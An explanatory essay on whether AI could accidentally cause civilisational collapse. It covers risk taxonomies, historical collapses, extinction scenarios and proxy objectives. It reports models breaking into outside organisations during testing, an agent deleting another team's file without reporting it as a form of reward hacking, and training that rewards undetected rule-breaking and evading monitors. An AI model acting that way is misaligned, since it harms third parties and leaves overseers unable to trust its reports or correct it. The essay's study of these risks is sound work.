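# Could civilisation automate its own collapse by accident, and how much weight should a small chance of AI catastrophe carry?

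## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter, reading a medical scan or writing a program. Some of the people who build it, and some who study it from outside, believe it could accidentally bring down the civilisation that uses it. Their argument makes two claims, and a person can accept either one without the other. The first is that AI could cause a large and lasting loss of the institutions, production and knowledge that support a population, either because people set its objectives wrongly or because of how they use it and come to rely on it. The second is that even a small probability of such a collapse should count heavily in policy.

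### Models, agents and deployment

An AI model is a computer program that takes in some input and produces an output from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to this definition that such a program is often created automatically, by learning from data. Much of the worry about accidents starts with this learning. In ordinary software, a programmer writes each instruction, such as one to refuse a payment if the account is empty. When the program goes wrong, somebody can find the faulty line and change it. The developers of a modern AI model instead set up a large network of simple calculating units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the "weights") when the network makes mistakes on its training examples.

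The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides this training into stages. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the general model to its job, often through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't. Developers train networks because, for many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rules. No programmer can list the instructions for telling a worried face from a tired one, yet a network can learn the pattern from examples. But developers poorly understand how the trained model works internally. They choose the examples and rewards, then have to test the model to find out what it does in situations that neither covered, and tests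 before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards.

An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window or a filter for harmful content. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. It can browse the web, run commands, edit files and place orders. People have less time to prevent an accident when an agent makes a mistake, because the agent has already acted, while a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until someone follows it.

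Deployment means putting a system to work for its intended purpose. A company can deploy a system externally, to customers or the public, or internally, to its own staff, where outsiders see little of it. One sensitive internal use is AI research and development. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading developers are delegating a growing share of this work to AI agents, so existing systems help to build their successors. Deployment can also go wrong without any change in the model, if a new use tolerates fewer errors. A model that makes one error in a thousand may be a fine drafting assistant but a terrible controller for a chemical plant.

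*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. Alignment differs from control, since sufficient safeguards might keep a misaligned system under control, and a system perfectly aligned to its developer might leave its users with less control than they expected.

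### The seven premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Societies are handing functions they cannot do without to AI systems.
2. Such systems can do harm that nobody intended.
3. Some of that harm could spread or build up faster than people correct it.
4. The result could be permanent.
5. So the probability of a permanent catastrophe of this kind is not negligible.
6. The loss would be so large that even a small probability justifies costly prevention.
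7. Measures exist that lower the probability at acceptable cost.

Observation can largely settle the first two premises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists healthcare and critical infrastructure among the settings where AI is already at work, but use alone does not establish premise 1. A hospital whose staff draft letters with AI has not handed over a function it cannot do without, because they can go back to typing. It would have done so if it had dismissed the people who knew how to run the ward without AI, because it could not go back quickly. There is recent evidence for premise 2. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing, and that Anthropic disclosed days later that three of its models had broken into three outside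 organisations. Neither company had set out to attack those organisations. The damage was limited and fell far short of anything in premises 3 and 4.

Those two premises concern the future, and both rest on the word "could". Premise 5 is presented as following from them, but it needs estimates of probability, which a list of possibilities cannot supply. Suppose that premise 1 already holds and that catastrophe needs three further steps: a serious unintended failure in some vital function, the failure growing faster than people can correct it, and permanent damage as a result. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, given the steps before it, can multiply the three chances to get 12.5%. Someone who gives each step 10% gets 0.1%, and someone who gives each step 1% gets one in a million. These figures are invented, but all three people can sincerely say that each step "could" happen, even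 though their highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than 100,000. A low figure for this route also wouldn't show that the total probability is low, because the total includes any other routes to catastrophe.

Premise 6 moves from fact to value. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives its simplest form in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026): if mathematicians could cut the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The arithmetic is correct, since a little over eight billion people are alive and one-thousandth of that is a little over eight million. But the argument assumes that expected value is the right guide when the probability is small and the loss is total, and that somebody can bring about the 0.1% reduction.

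That second assumption belongs to premise 7, which people tend to skip in public debate. A government that accepts the other six premises but concludes that no available measure would change the odds has no reason to spend money on prevention. If prevention slows the rollout of AI, it also postpones whatever good the technology would have done in the meantime, in medicine for instance, and "acceptable" has to cover that loss as well as the money spent.

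### Accident, misuse and harm from many separate choices

In this argument, an accident is harm that nobody involved intended, while misuse is harm that a person sets out to do with AI's help. Accidents come in two forms that call for different remedies. In the first, a particular system fails or someone deploys it badly, and investigators can find the fault. In the second, every system does roughly what its owner asked, and the harm comes from the combination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks in a similar way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which result from widespread deployment across society and the economy.

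*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, sorts the cases more finely by who is accountable. Its method comes from fault-tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from the disaster and ask a series of questions that together cover every way of reaching it. A "yes" to each question below leads to the next.

| Question | Where "no" leads | Example | Kind of harm |
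|---|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility | The 2010 "flash crash" | Emergent accident |
| Did the creators expect a major effect on society? | Type 2, bigger than expected | Artificial hate speech, made to train a filter, leaks onto the internet | Accident |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3, worse than expected | A popular product makes its users distrust one another | Accident |
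| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | Type 4, wilful indifference | A firm keeps a harmful feature because it pays | Accident, though a foreseen one |
| Were they acting for a state? | Type 5, criminal weaponisation ("yes" leads to Type 6, state weaponisation) | Terrorism; war | Misuse |

The last column describes their types in this argument's terms. In the flash crash, trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. No single firm caused the crash, and it would have been hard to place in an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, because he presumed that a system's creators share one intention.

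Critch and Russell put little weight on the fact that their tree covers every case. They point out that sorting disasters by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. A taxonomy is useful when it reveals risks or suggests remedies, and theirs does so mainly through Type 1.

Two years later, Critch returned to the subject with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). They consider only events that kill all or almost all humans, and they start with a different question, whether an intent to kill lay behind the event. If not, they class the omnicide as unintentional. If so, they classify it by whether the intent came from states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. A scenario that fits several of these five categories goes into the earliest one. Their taxonomy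 is narrower than the argument about collapse because it leaves out disasters that most people survive without functioning institutions, and it deliberately excludes extinction through falling birth rates.

Three cases show where the lines hold and where they blur.

#### A model trained towards the wrong target

Critch and Russell imagine an email assistant that suggests replies and privately explains to the user why each might be wise. It learns from positive feedback, which it receives whenever the user sends a suggestion. Users send more suggestions when the explanations make them nervous, so the assistant gradually shifts towards warning them about who might take offence. Over some years, a large part of the population grows anxious and secretive. The company wanted to be helpful, but it measured whether users sent the suggestions. The outcome is an accident under any reading of the term,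 and it is Type 3 in the table.

If the wrong target had instead led a far more capable system to kill people deliberately, as a step towards something else, Critch and Tsimerman would class this as intentional omnicide by AI. Their story for that category ends with AI systems consuming the biosphere, including humans, as building material and fuel, though no person wanted this. An argument about accidents has to go by the intentions of people rather than those of AI systems, so it counts such a case as an accident.

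In real incidents, the fault in the model and the fault in its deployment can depend on each other. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's explanation of its July break-ins changed. The company first called them operational failures more than alignment failures, since staff had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it emphasised the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Both explanations can be true, because the open connection gave the models an opportunity that a more cautious model would not have taken.

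#### A retaliation that leaders threatened and did not want

In Critch and Tsimerman's story of omnicide by states, governments hand their drone fleets to AI and write their "red lines" into the software. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten the rules. Somebody crosses a line, a fleet counterattacks at once, the counterattack crosses one of the other side's more serious lines, and the exchange grows into a war that kills almost everyone. At some point the leaders want to reverse the process, but this is difficult in practice and looks weak to voters.

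Critch and Tsimerman class this as intentional. They appeal to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a killer who aims at one person and also kills bystanders has murdered them all. Somebody in the story meant to kill some people, so under their rule the whole event counts as intentional. Critch and Russell's questions lead to a similar classification, Type 6, because states built the system to do harm.

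There are good grounds for disputing this. Transferred intent moves an existing intention from one victim to another, but a leader who automates a threat may have no victim in mind, since a deterrent is meant never to be tested. If a drone strays over a border through a navigation error and the software retaliates, no one at that moment intends anyone's death. The story describes the early automated policies as overly zealous in their counterattacks, which sounds much like a design fault. One can reply that a leader who arms a machine to kill under a set condition has agreed to the killing in advance, and that calling the outcome an accident understates that leader's responsibility.

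The reply is much more persuasive about blame than about prevention. A delay before firing, a person who had to confirm the order, and a reliable way to recall the fleets would have stopped this war, and engineers would ask for the same safeguards to prevent an accident. A ban on malicious use would not have stopped it, since every government in the story believed it was defending itself. An inquiry into accidental collapse has to include the escalation, which was unintended even though the threat was deliberate.

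#### An economy that stops serving people

The last case, which Critch and Russell call the "production web", involves no threats. Companies adopt software that manages staff and finances better than managers do. Fully automated companies can make deals faster and prefer to trade with others that are equally fast, so companies that keep people in charge fall behind. Eventually a group of automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need. They then have no commercial reason to look after human welfare, and people depend on them too heavily to switch them off. Critch and Tsimerman's example of unintentional omnicide follows a similar path and ends in mass starvation.

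This case falls into equivalent categories in the two taxonomies, Type 1 in the earlier one and unintentional in the later. It is also the hardest of the three to act on. With the email assistant there is a company to sue and a measurement to correct, but here each firm has made a defensible choice. Critch and Russell conclude that some institution would have to watch how automated systems interact across the whole world economy, and they think this would require a new technical discipline. They compare the situation to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate.

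### From Wiener to the dispute of 2026

The core of premises 2 and 3 is more than sixty years old. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, presented it in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He was discussing learning machines, specifically checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He argued that a machine pursues the aim people give it, which may differ from the aim they have, so they need to check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they want. He also argued that because machines act faster than people understand them, those in charge may learn too late that they should have switched one off. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity,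 which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. Another is a machine that learns strategy from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener's main point was that a machine with no objectives of its own can do great damage if people describe theirs badly. The ABC News article credits him with a more dramatic and more easily dismissed warning, that intelligent machines would seek to accomplish their own objectives.

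Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and legal scholar, was an early advocate of premises 6 and 7. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) sorted disasters into natural catastrophes, scientific accidents, unintended consequences of productive activity, and deliberate attacks. The last three categories come close to accident, emergent harm and misuse. Posner argued that the worst risks deserve more effort than they get, and that cost-benefit analysis can help to assess them even when the probabilities are little better than informed guesses. AI is a minor topic in the book, and he did not analyse its risk in depth. In passages collected in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced AI, he names AI among possible scientific accidents and warns that robots might prove "indiscriminately destructive" unless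 carefully programmed. Parson (2007) reports in *The Big One* that Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat.

Reviewers found Posner's conclusions more convincing than his method. Parson agreed that all four risks Posner examined, from asteroids to bioterrorism, deserved more attention, but judged the general framework thin and unevenly applied. In *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked how anyone can know that society is doing too little about these risks if nobody knows how big they are. He called this the weakest link. The question applies at least as strongly to AI, which has no equivalent of the asteroid catalogue.

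By 2023 AI had become a central concern. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement's brevity helped it gather signatures. Because it gave no probability, mechanism or proposed measures, people who disagreed about most of the seven premises could all sign it.

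The disagreements became public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His post had more than 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A senior Pentagon official rejected the warning as a "doom loop".

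Two objections to the argument deserve attention. The first concerns motive. The critics quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gave no rival estimate, but charged that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours incumbents. The charge fits Coxon poorly, since he left two months before his shares would have vested. A motive to exaggerate does not show that a claim is false, but it does weaken insiders' testimony as evidence for premise 5. The second objection is to premise 3. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. If he is right, people can keep up with the failures now on record using methods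 they already have. But Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, said in Hall's article that a collective of 10,000 coordinating agents will at some point figure out a way.

The dispute also exposed a problem in Critch and Russell's tree. Under its questions, a developer who expects a substantial risk to society but intends no harm falls into Type 4, wilful indifference. Hubinger expects such a risk. He also wrote that he believes Anthropic is trying its best, and that it does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. "Indifference" is the wrong word for that position. The tree has no branch for people who foresee a catastrophe, fear it and keep building. After the warnings of 2026, an accident at one of these companies would probably belong in such a branch.

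## What civilisational collapse means and whether it could be permanent

Premise 4 is that a collapse caused by AI could be permanent. People disagree about it partly because they have different events in mind, so four outcomes need separate names.

| Outcome | What people lose | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disruption | Vital services, for days or months, perhaps with many deaths | The institutions and skills to restore them |
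| Recoverable collapse | Institutions, production and knowledge, for decades or centuries | Enough to rebuild eventually |
| Irreversible collapse | The same things, for good | Their lives, but no way back |
| Extinction | Everything | Nothing |

A disaster need not pass through these one by one, since a lethal enough event could kill everyone without a collapse first. People living ten years after a collapse could not tell which of the two middle rows described their situation, because the difference depends on what later generations manage to do.

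### Counting deaths

Researchers who want a question with a checkable answer usually replace words like "collapse" with a number of deaths. Here are four possible thresholds, compared with a world population of about 8.3 billion.

| Deaths | Share of humanity | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0000006% | Practically everyone |
| 830 million | 10% | 7.5 billion, about the population of 2016 |
| 5 billion | 60% | 3.3 billion, about the population of 1965 |
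| Everyone | 100% | None |

Estimates of "major risks" from AI depend heavily on which events count as major. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. For a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, in which more than 10% of people die within five years, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

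Thresholds that combine deaths with money are especially hard to interpret. A study that the University of Queensland (2026) announced counts an outcome as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, enough to meet the financial threshold, but nobody would call it the collapse of a civilisation. Other questions combine different kinds of outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. A researcher who gave that answer might have assigned nearly all of that 5% to extinction, or almost none.

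Deaths are also a poor measure of collapse. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans within about five years, far beyond the 10% threshold, yet most of Europe's kingdoms, courts and universities carried on. A long failure of payment systems and electricity could wreck institutions before it killed many people. Even five billion deaths would leave about as many people as were alive in the early 1960s, though they would be living among the ruins of a much larger economy. Their number alone would not determine whether they could rebuild it.

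### When a loss counts as permanent

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, rather than by the number of deaths. This includes both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines what "potential" could mean here and finds that the obvious reading fails.

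On that reading, potential is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves tests this definition with a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown, but which advanced technology will otherwise keep in power until humanity dies out. The best possible future is as good as before, so by this definition potential has not fallen and the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, though most people would say it is. Greaves concludes that the sensible measure is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An existential catastrophe is then an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She does not specify how large, but suggests that 90% or 50% would both be reasonable.

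Some invented figures show how this affects premise 4. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, a future of permanent subsistence 5, and immediate extinction 0, and that humanity's prospects today are worth 80. After a collapse with a 20% chance of recovery, the expected value is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24, a loss of 70%. This collapse is existential if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%. The chance of recovery has to be below about 37% for a collapse to meet the lower threshold, and below about 3% to meet the higher one. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a collapse, including the odds of recovery, and still disagree about whether it was existential.

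Greaves also sees a problem with measuring an event's badness by how much worse the future looks once people learn of it. Suppose that AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else reasonably hopes for its overthrow. When the public finds out, its expectations for the future plunge. By this measure, the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe, which seems wrong because the harm happened at the takeover. Greaves prefers to ask what an event would bring about, rather than what it would be evidence for. Similarly, survivors of a collapse who discovered that they could not rebuild would be learning of a loss that had already happened.

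She also considers whether to require permanence separately. In one deliberately unrealistic case, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom suffer terribly, and life returns to normal after 2200. The total loss could equal that of extinction, but the future after 2200 is intact, so requiring permanence excludes the case. It also excludes a collapse that kills billions but ends in full recovery two centuries later, even though that would be the worst event in recorded history.

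### From a hazard to a failed recovery

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential outcomes into three endpoints. The first is extinction, meaning the death of every living human. The second is irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost any realistic way of regaining influence over civilisation's direction. Disempowerment can develop gradually, without a disaster.

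For the routes that do involve a disaster, they set out a chain. An AI-related hazard has serious real-world effects, the effects spread widely, and attempts to intervene fail, resulting in a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The outcome is existential only if preservation and recovery then fail too. They insist that each link needs its own evidence. For example, a demonstration that an AI agent can break into a power company's network bears on the early links, but hardly at all on whether people could rebuild a grid.

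Their accounting puts recovery into the arithmetic:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without that catastrophe)

Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints once the catastrophe has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no numbers, so the 5% chance of catastrophe used here is only an illustration. At 5%, this route contributes 0.5% to the total if Q is 90% and 0.05% if Q is 99%. Two people who agree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe can therefore differ tenfold about the existential risk from this route because one is more confident of recovery. The last term covers gradual disempowerment, and leaving it out means assuming that its probability is zero.

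The formula also shows that the share of catastrophes that are permanent can mislead as a measure of progress. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible futures, 100 contain a catastrophe, and 10 of those catastrophes are permanent. A safety programme prevents 60 of the recoverable catastrophes and two of the permanent ones. Eight of the remaining 38 are permanent, so the chance that a catastrophe proves permanent has risen from 10% to 21%. This could look as if recovery has become harder, but the programme has made both recoverable and permanent catastrophes less likely.

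### What earlier collapses show

Historians and archaeologists have studied many collapses, though none was global. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of social complexity, meaning the officials, specialists and layers of organisation that a society maintains. His explanation is economic. Societies solve problems by adding complexity, which brings large benefits at first, but each addition takes more resources and achieves less. Eventually a shock that the society could once have absorbed brings it down, because it has no reserves and many of its members no longer think it worth supporting. In the later Roman Empire, on his account, taxpayers bore the growing cost of an army and bureaucracy that only preserved the gains of earlier conquests.

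Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, puts more of the blame on elites. According to the summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, he argues that corrupt elites captured the states that later fell and seized resources from communities and private owners. *The People's History of Collapse*, an essay that draws on his book and other research, likewise concludes that inequality makes societies fragile and that democratic participation makes them more resilient. The two explanations are compatible, since an elite taking a growing share for itself is one way that complexity can stop being worthwhile.

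Both authors also doubt that collapse is always a disaster for those who live through it. Tainter thought that shedding costly institutions could be a reasonable response to poor returns, and Kemp finds that the general population has often fared better in a collapse than the richest 1%. The evidence for such comparisons is thin. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes that Kemp is aware that 99.99% of the people who lived in those millennia are missing from the historical record.

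Recovery could take centuries even when the land and people remained. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for roughly 400 years. They regained it by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from the eastern Mediterranean. The survivors of a worldwide collapse might have no literate neighbours to learn from.

Past recoveries offer only limited reassurance that a future collapse would not be permanent. Accounts of Kemp's book differ on how many cases it covers. The wiki gives 324, while Carrington (2025), in *'Self-termination is most likely'*, a Guardian interview with Kemp, gives more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. Suppose, generously, that all 324 collapses eventually ended in recovery. If each had carried an independent 1% chance of being permanent, there would still have been about a 4% chance of 324 recoveries in a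 row. Even a perfect record could therefore not exclude a risk slightly below 1% per collapse, and that record would cover only regional collapses.

Kemp's publisher says that a future collapse will probably be "global, swift and irreversible". The case for "global" and "swift" is fairly strong, because countries now share supply chains, networks and software. But such a collapse need not be irreversible, because it can reach every country within a week and still leave people who can rebuild. A column in Scoop, a New Zealand news site, objects to drawing any lessons about humanity's future from its past. That objection is too broad, because the past does show what rebuilding required, but it does give some reason to doubt confident claims about an event with no precedent.

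### What survivors would need

Recovery needs people, food, knowledge and energy that survivors can get at, and the cause of the collapse has to stop. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Reviving industry would take far more, because a few thousand people cannot staff a steelworks, the mines that supply it and the farms that feed the workers.

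The food supply would be most at risk in the first year or two. Farms in rich countries depend on diesel, manufactured fertiliser and seed delivered by lorry, and few city dwellers know how to grow a crop. This is a reason to expect a modern collapse to go deeper than Rome's, because most people in Roman times worked the land. But a collapse that began in software would not damage the soil or climate, whereas a nuclear war could darken the sky and ruin harvests for years.

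Knowledge looks like both the greatest strength and the greatest weakness of the modern world. Libraries on every inhabited continent hold copies of the same textbooks, and anyone who knows that germs cause disease has an advantage over every Roman doctor. But much recent knowledge is stored on computers that need electricity, and a manual cannot replace someone who has done the job. The more of its vital work a society hands to AI, the fewer such people it has. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society can keep its equipment and experts and still lose the ability to bring them together where they are needed.

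A second industrial revolution would probably be slower than the first, but far from impossible. The usual reason for pessimism is that survivors might lack energy, because miners have exhausted many of the shallow coal seams that early industry relied on, and deeper deposits need machines that survivors might not have. However, some of today's largest coal mines are open pits, so not all the remaining coal is deep underground. Survivors could also use water power and salvage vast quantities of refined metal from cars and girders.

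None of these four shortages is a strong reason to expect a collapse to be permanent. The last requirement, that the cause of the collapse stops, is harder to judge, and it matters most when the question is extinction rather than collapse.

### Why extinction needs an argument of its own

Many people on remote islands, in the Arctic and in isolated mountain communities depend on global supply chains much less than a Londoner does. A process that destroys every major city may not reach them, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill them too.

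RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025 to find out whether such an explanation exists. Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, without considering whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

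The team found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Vermeer writes that even if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads exploded, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few to irradiate all usable farmland. The team could not rule out extinction by disease, but isolated communities would make it difficult. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the death rate would have to exceed 99.9999% to leave fewer than 5,000. The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but mass production of far more powerful greenhouse gases could, although the team was unsure how AI would be instrumental in this.

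In each scenario, the AI would need four things:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating once there were no people to maintain it.

Vermeer concludes that the attempt would fail without all four capabilities, and that none of the scenarios could happen "by accident", by which he means that extinction would require an actor aiming at it. He also says that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. If faulty training gave an AI the objective of extinction, the result would still be an accident on its makers' part. The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that careless use of AI could kill everyone as a side effect, at least by these three means, but much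 weaker evidence against misalignment doing so.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's warning that survivors would still be at risk, because a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The quoted passages also warn that an attacker could combine methods so that no single one had to kill everybody.

The main reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), came from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks. The Observatory objects that a far more capable AI need not limit itself to three methods that human researchers thought of. Its better argument is that an AI could take control without killing everyone, as conquerors usually do, and cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the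 bombing of Rotterdam, which by the Observatory's figures killed 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or about 0.01%.

The Dutch example also counts against the conclusion, because outside armies ended the occupation after five years. But nobody would be outside a global loss of control, and the underlying point still holds. RAND mostly asked how many people would survive a blow. After a single shock, survivors can hide, adapt and have children while the danger fades. A cause that continues and adapts gives them no such break, since it can learn where they are and try something else. If a single shock has a 1% chance of killing the last survivors, they have a 99% chance of coming through. If they face that 1% chance every year, they have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries.

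Such a cause would have to keep operating after the civilisation that built it had collapsed, which is RAND's fourth requirement. Today's AI could not, because it runs in data centres that need a working grid, spare parts and technicians. RAND expects that infrastructure to shut down once enough people have died. A collapse caused by present systems would therefore probably destroy those systems too, and the survivors could rebuild without interference from them. That would change if machines ran the mines, power stations and chip factories without human help, as they do in Critch and Russell's story of the production web. People could then lose the means of supporting themselves while the machines that caused the loss kept running.

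## Systems that pursue something other than what was meant

Premise 2 is that AI systems can do harm nobody intended. In the simplest case, a single system behaves in ways its developers did not want, and the way they train models allows this to happen.

### How training sets an objective

In reinforcement learning, developers give a model a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and the model makes many attempts. A grader scores each attempt. The grader can be a person, another model, or software that tests the repaired program. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats.

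This cycle leaves the model with a set of tendencies that produced good scores during training, but it does not write an objective into the model. The developers hope that these tendencies add up to the aim they had in mind. The tendencies may fail to do so because the score did not measure that aim, because the model learned a different aim that earned the same score, or because the model is used in conditions that training never included.

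### When the score is not the thing wanted

A score that stands in for the real aim is called a proxy. Suppose an AI system plans a region's electricity supply, and its developers reward it for every pound it saves. It closes spare power stations, saving £10 million a year for each percentage point of spare capacity it cuts. Cutting x points also makes blackouts more likely, at an expected cost of £0.5x² million a year. Each further point adds more to this cost than the one before, because the region hardly ever needs the first stations to close but needs the last ones every cold evening. In millions of pounds a year, the system's score is therefore 10x, while the region's real gain is 10x − 0.5x².

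| Cut in spare capacity | Saving (the score) | Expected cost of blackouts | Real gain to the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | £20m | £2m | £18m |
| 5 points | £50m | £12.5m | £37.5m |
| 10 points | £100m | £50m | £50m |
| 20 points | £200m | £200m | £0 |
| 30 points | £300m | £450m | −£150m |

A weak optimiser, which can only make small changes to the existing plan, might achieve a cut of five points, which would benefit the region. Up to ten points, every plan with a higher score is also a better plan, so testers who stayed within that range would never find a case where the score and the aim diverged. A strong optimiser that can redesign the whole network will make the largest cut it can. If that is 30 points, the region will be £150 million a year worse off than under the existing plan.

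The developers could try to fix this by subtracting the cost of blackouts from the score, but they would have to estimate that cost. If their estimate is half the true figure, the best-scoring plan is a cut of 20 points, which avoids the £150 million loss but gains the region nothing.

Real models also find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent was measured by the space it freed. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Gray Swan ran leading models through 25 such scenarios, and the rate of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reward hacking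 can't be a fixed feature of the technology if rates vary this much, and some developers have evidently learned to reduce it. It may also matter beyond the tasks themselves. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests, mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

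Developers can penalise only the cheating they detect. Baum (2026) analyses the incentives this creates in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. In an invented example, an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task. If it respects the safety rules, it finishes 40% of the time and averages 4 points. If it breaks them, it finishes 90% of the time, which is worth 9 points, but a monitor catches 30% of violations and deducts 10 points for each, so the average is 6. Training will therefore favour breaking the rules. A monitor that caught more than half of all violations would reverse the result, but the same training can make the agent better at avoiding the monitor, which lowers the detection rate again. Baum concludes that in such a set-up more training can make a system less safe. His analysis identifies the direction of the incentive, but experiments are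 needed to show how far real models follow it.

### A different goal with the same score

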